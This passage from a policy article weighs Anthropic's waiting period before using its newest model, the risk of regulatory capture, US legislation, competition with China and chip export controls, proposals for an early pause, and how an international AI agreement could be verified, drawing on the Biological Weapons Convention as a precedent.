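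In his model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues also delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's delay is therefore justified only if the safety work done in the meantime is valuable enough. Amodei says the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

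The exemptions in waiting periods are an obvious loophole. Anthropic's waiting period exempts work on safety, alignment and security, and Tech Trenches objects that the company alone decides what counts as such work. Even honest people can struggle to tell which work is exempt, because a method that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it more useful for research. A waiting period required by law would need someone inside the company to watch what the new model was doing.

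Lifland would like a longer wait and limits on how much computing power companies may use for AI research. He thinks such limits are more promising than letting officials block a model whose safety lags behind its capabilities, because nobody yet knows how to assess that lag reliably.

#### Who would regulate the regulator?

The charge of regulatory capture applies to these proposals too. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in September to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules. A rule that applies only at the frontier partly addresses this concern because it burdens the leaders most. While Anthropic waits 75 days to use its best model for research, a company a few months behind can keep catching up. Testing and audits don't give newcomers this advantage.

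Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the regulator is the weak point. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei wrote pages on aligning AI and nothing on aligning the officials who could switch it off. The Department of War's blacklisting of Anthropic gives his complaint some support, since officials with the power to stop a training run could also use it against a company they disliked.

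Amodei wants a defined process for such decisions so that officials cannot make them secretly or arbitrarily. Lifland expects judgements to be disputed under any process, but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the public's risk against their own profit. A fixed waiting period leaves less room for favouritism than a decision about whether a model is safe enough, although an agency that could extend the period would regain some discretion.

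Among American companies, a law would weaken the claim that others would do the work anyway and reduce the disadvantage of slowing down first. It could also make the less careful companies safer. In the break-even calculation, that would lower *R*, the risk if a rival builds the decisive system, whereas a cautious developer's own precautions lower only *r*, the risk if that developer builds it.

Congress had passed no such law by December 2026, and the 14-day rule still bound only Anthropic. Republicans and Democrats were working on bills in both chambers, and OpenAI said it would support "whatever we can get through". Lotz reported growing calls for restrictions as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift.

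### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

An American law does not bind Chinese developers, so the argument about careless rivals applies to countries as well as companies. In September, Trump said of the campaign against AI and data centres that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*.

How much this matters depends on the length of the delay and the size of the lead, which Amodei thinks is rarely more than six to 12 months. By Lifland's estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up two to five of those months, so developers might be able to wait that long and stay ahead. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too.

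Amodei's answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips. He supports three export bills, according to Mowshowitz. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would give each chamber of Congress 30 days to review and possibly block licences to sell advanced AI chips to foreign adversaries, and would forbid sales of chips more powerful than Nvidia's H200, as Esposito and Sergi (2026) explain in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, especially when judged by whether China would push the frontier much further by itself.

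Chip controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by calling for cooperation and rejecting attempts to hold back Chinese technology. Supporters of controls can reply that China has more reason to bargain if it is behind and wants the controls lifted.

#### An early pause as an opening offer

Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show how much of his objection is about China, since his other two reasons would apply even to a worldwide pause.

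Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race. Even then, he would go as slowly as possible without losing, and try to slow China down too.

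The two men mainly disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei seems to think that good choices, with a modest slowdown at home, could make the risk very small. Lifland expects this to take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he sees no safe route without China's cooperation. Protecting a lead of several months does little good by itself if Lifland is right, but if Amodei is right, a pause could lose the lead that gives a careful country time to finish the safety work.

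During an early pause, China could also prolong the talks while it caught up, so American negotiators would have to decide in advance what would make them abandon the talks. But the United States could then restart research, which makes a pause less risky than an irreversible concession.

#### What verification would need

Frontier training takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres whose size and electricity use are hard to hide. Governments could therefore count chips and inspect the biggest sites. It would be harder to find out what the chips were being used for, because the same hardware can train a new model or serve customers. A waiting period would be harder still to verify, since inspectors would have to know when a company had finished a model and what its researchers then used it for.

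Inspectors would also need access that companies already hesitate to give to people they chose themselves. METR's staff at Anthropic cannot see the architecture of its models, and a Chinese official would presumably see less. But a working agreement could make some precautions less demanding. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic suggests that parties to a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

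The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a treaty has no inspections. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, and most major powers agreed to a ban in 1972. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly expanded its programme, as Russia's president admitted 20 years later. Both sides of the debate over slowing down AI can cite this history, because one country's restraint helped bring about a treaty and its main rival then cheated. But Nixon gave up weapons that his generals did not much value, whereas AI is already worth a great deal of money to the countries that would have to limit it.

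A verified agreement between the leading states would most fully answer the claim that others would build the technology anyway, but by December 2026 it was the option furthest from being achieved. The United States and China had taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but they were also building separate alliances. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members, while the United States led a group of 24 focused on chips and their supply chains. As of August, only Kazakhstan had joined both, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*.
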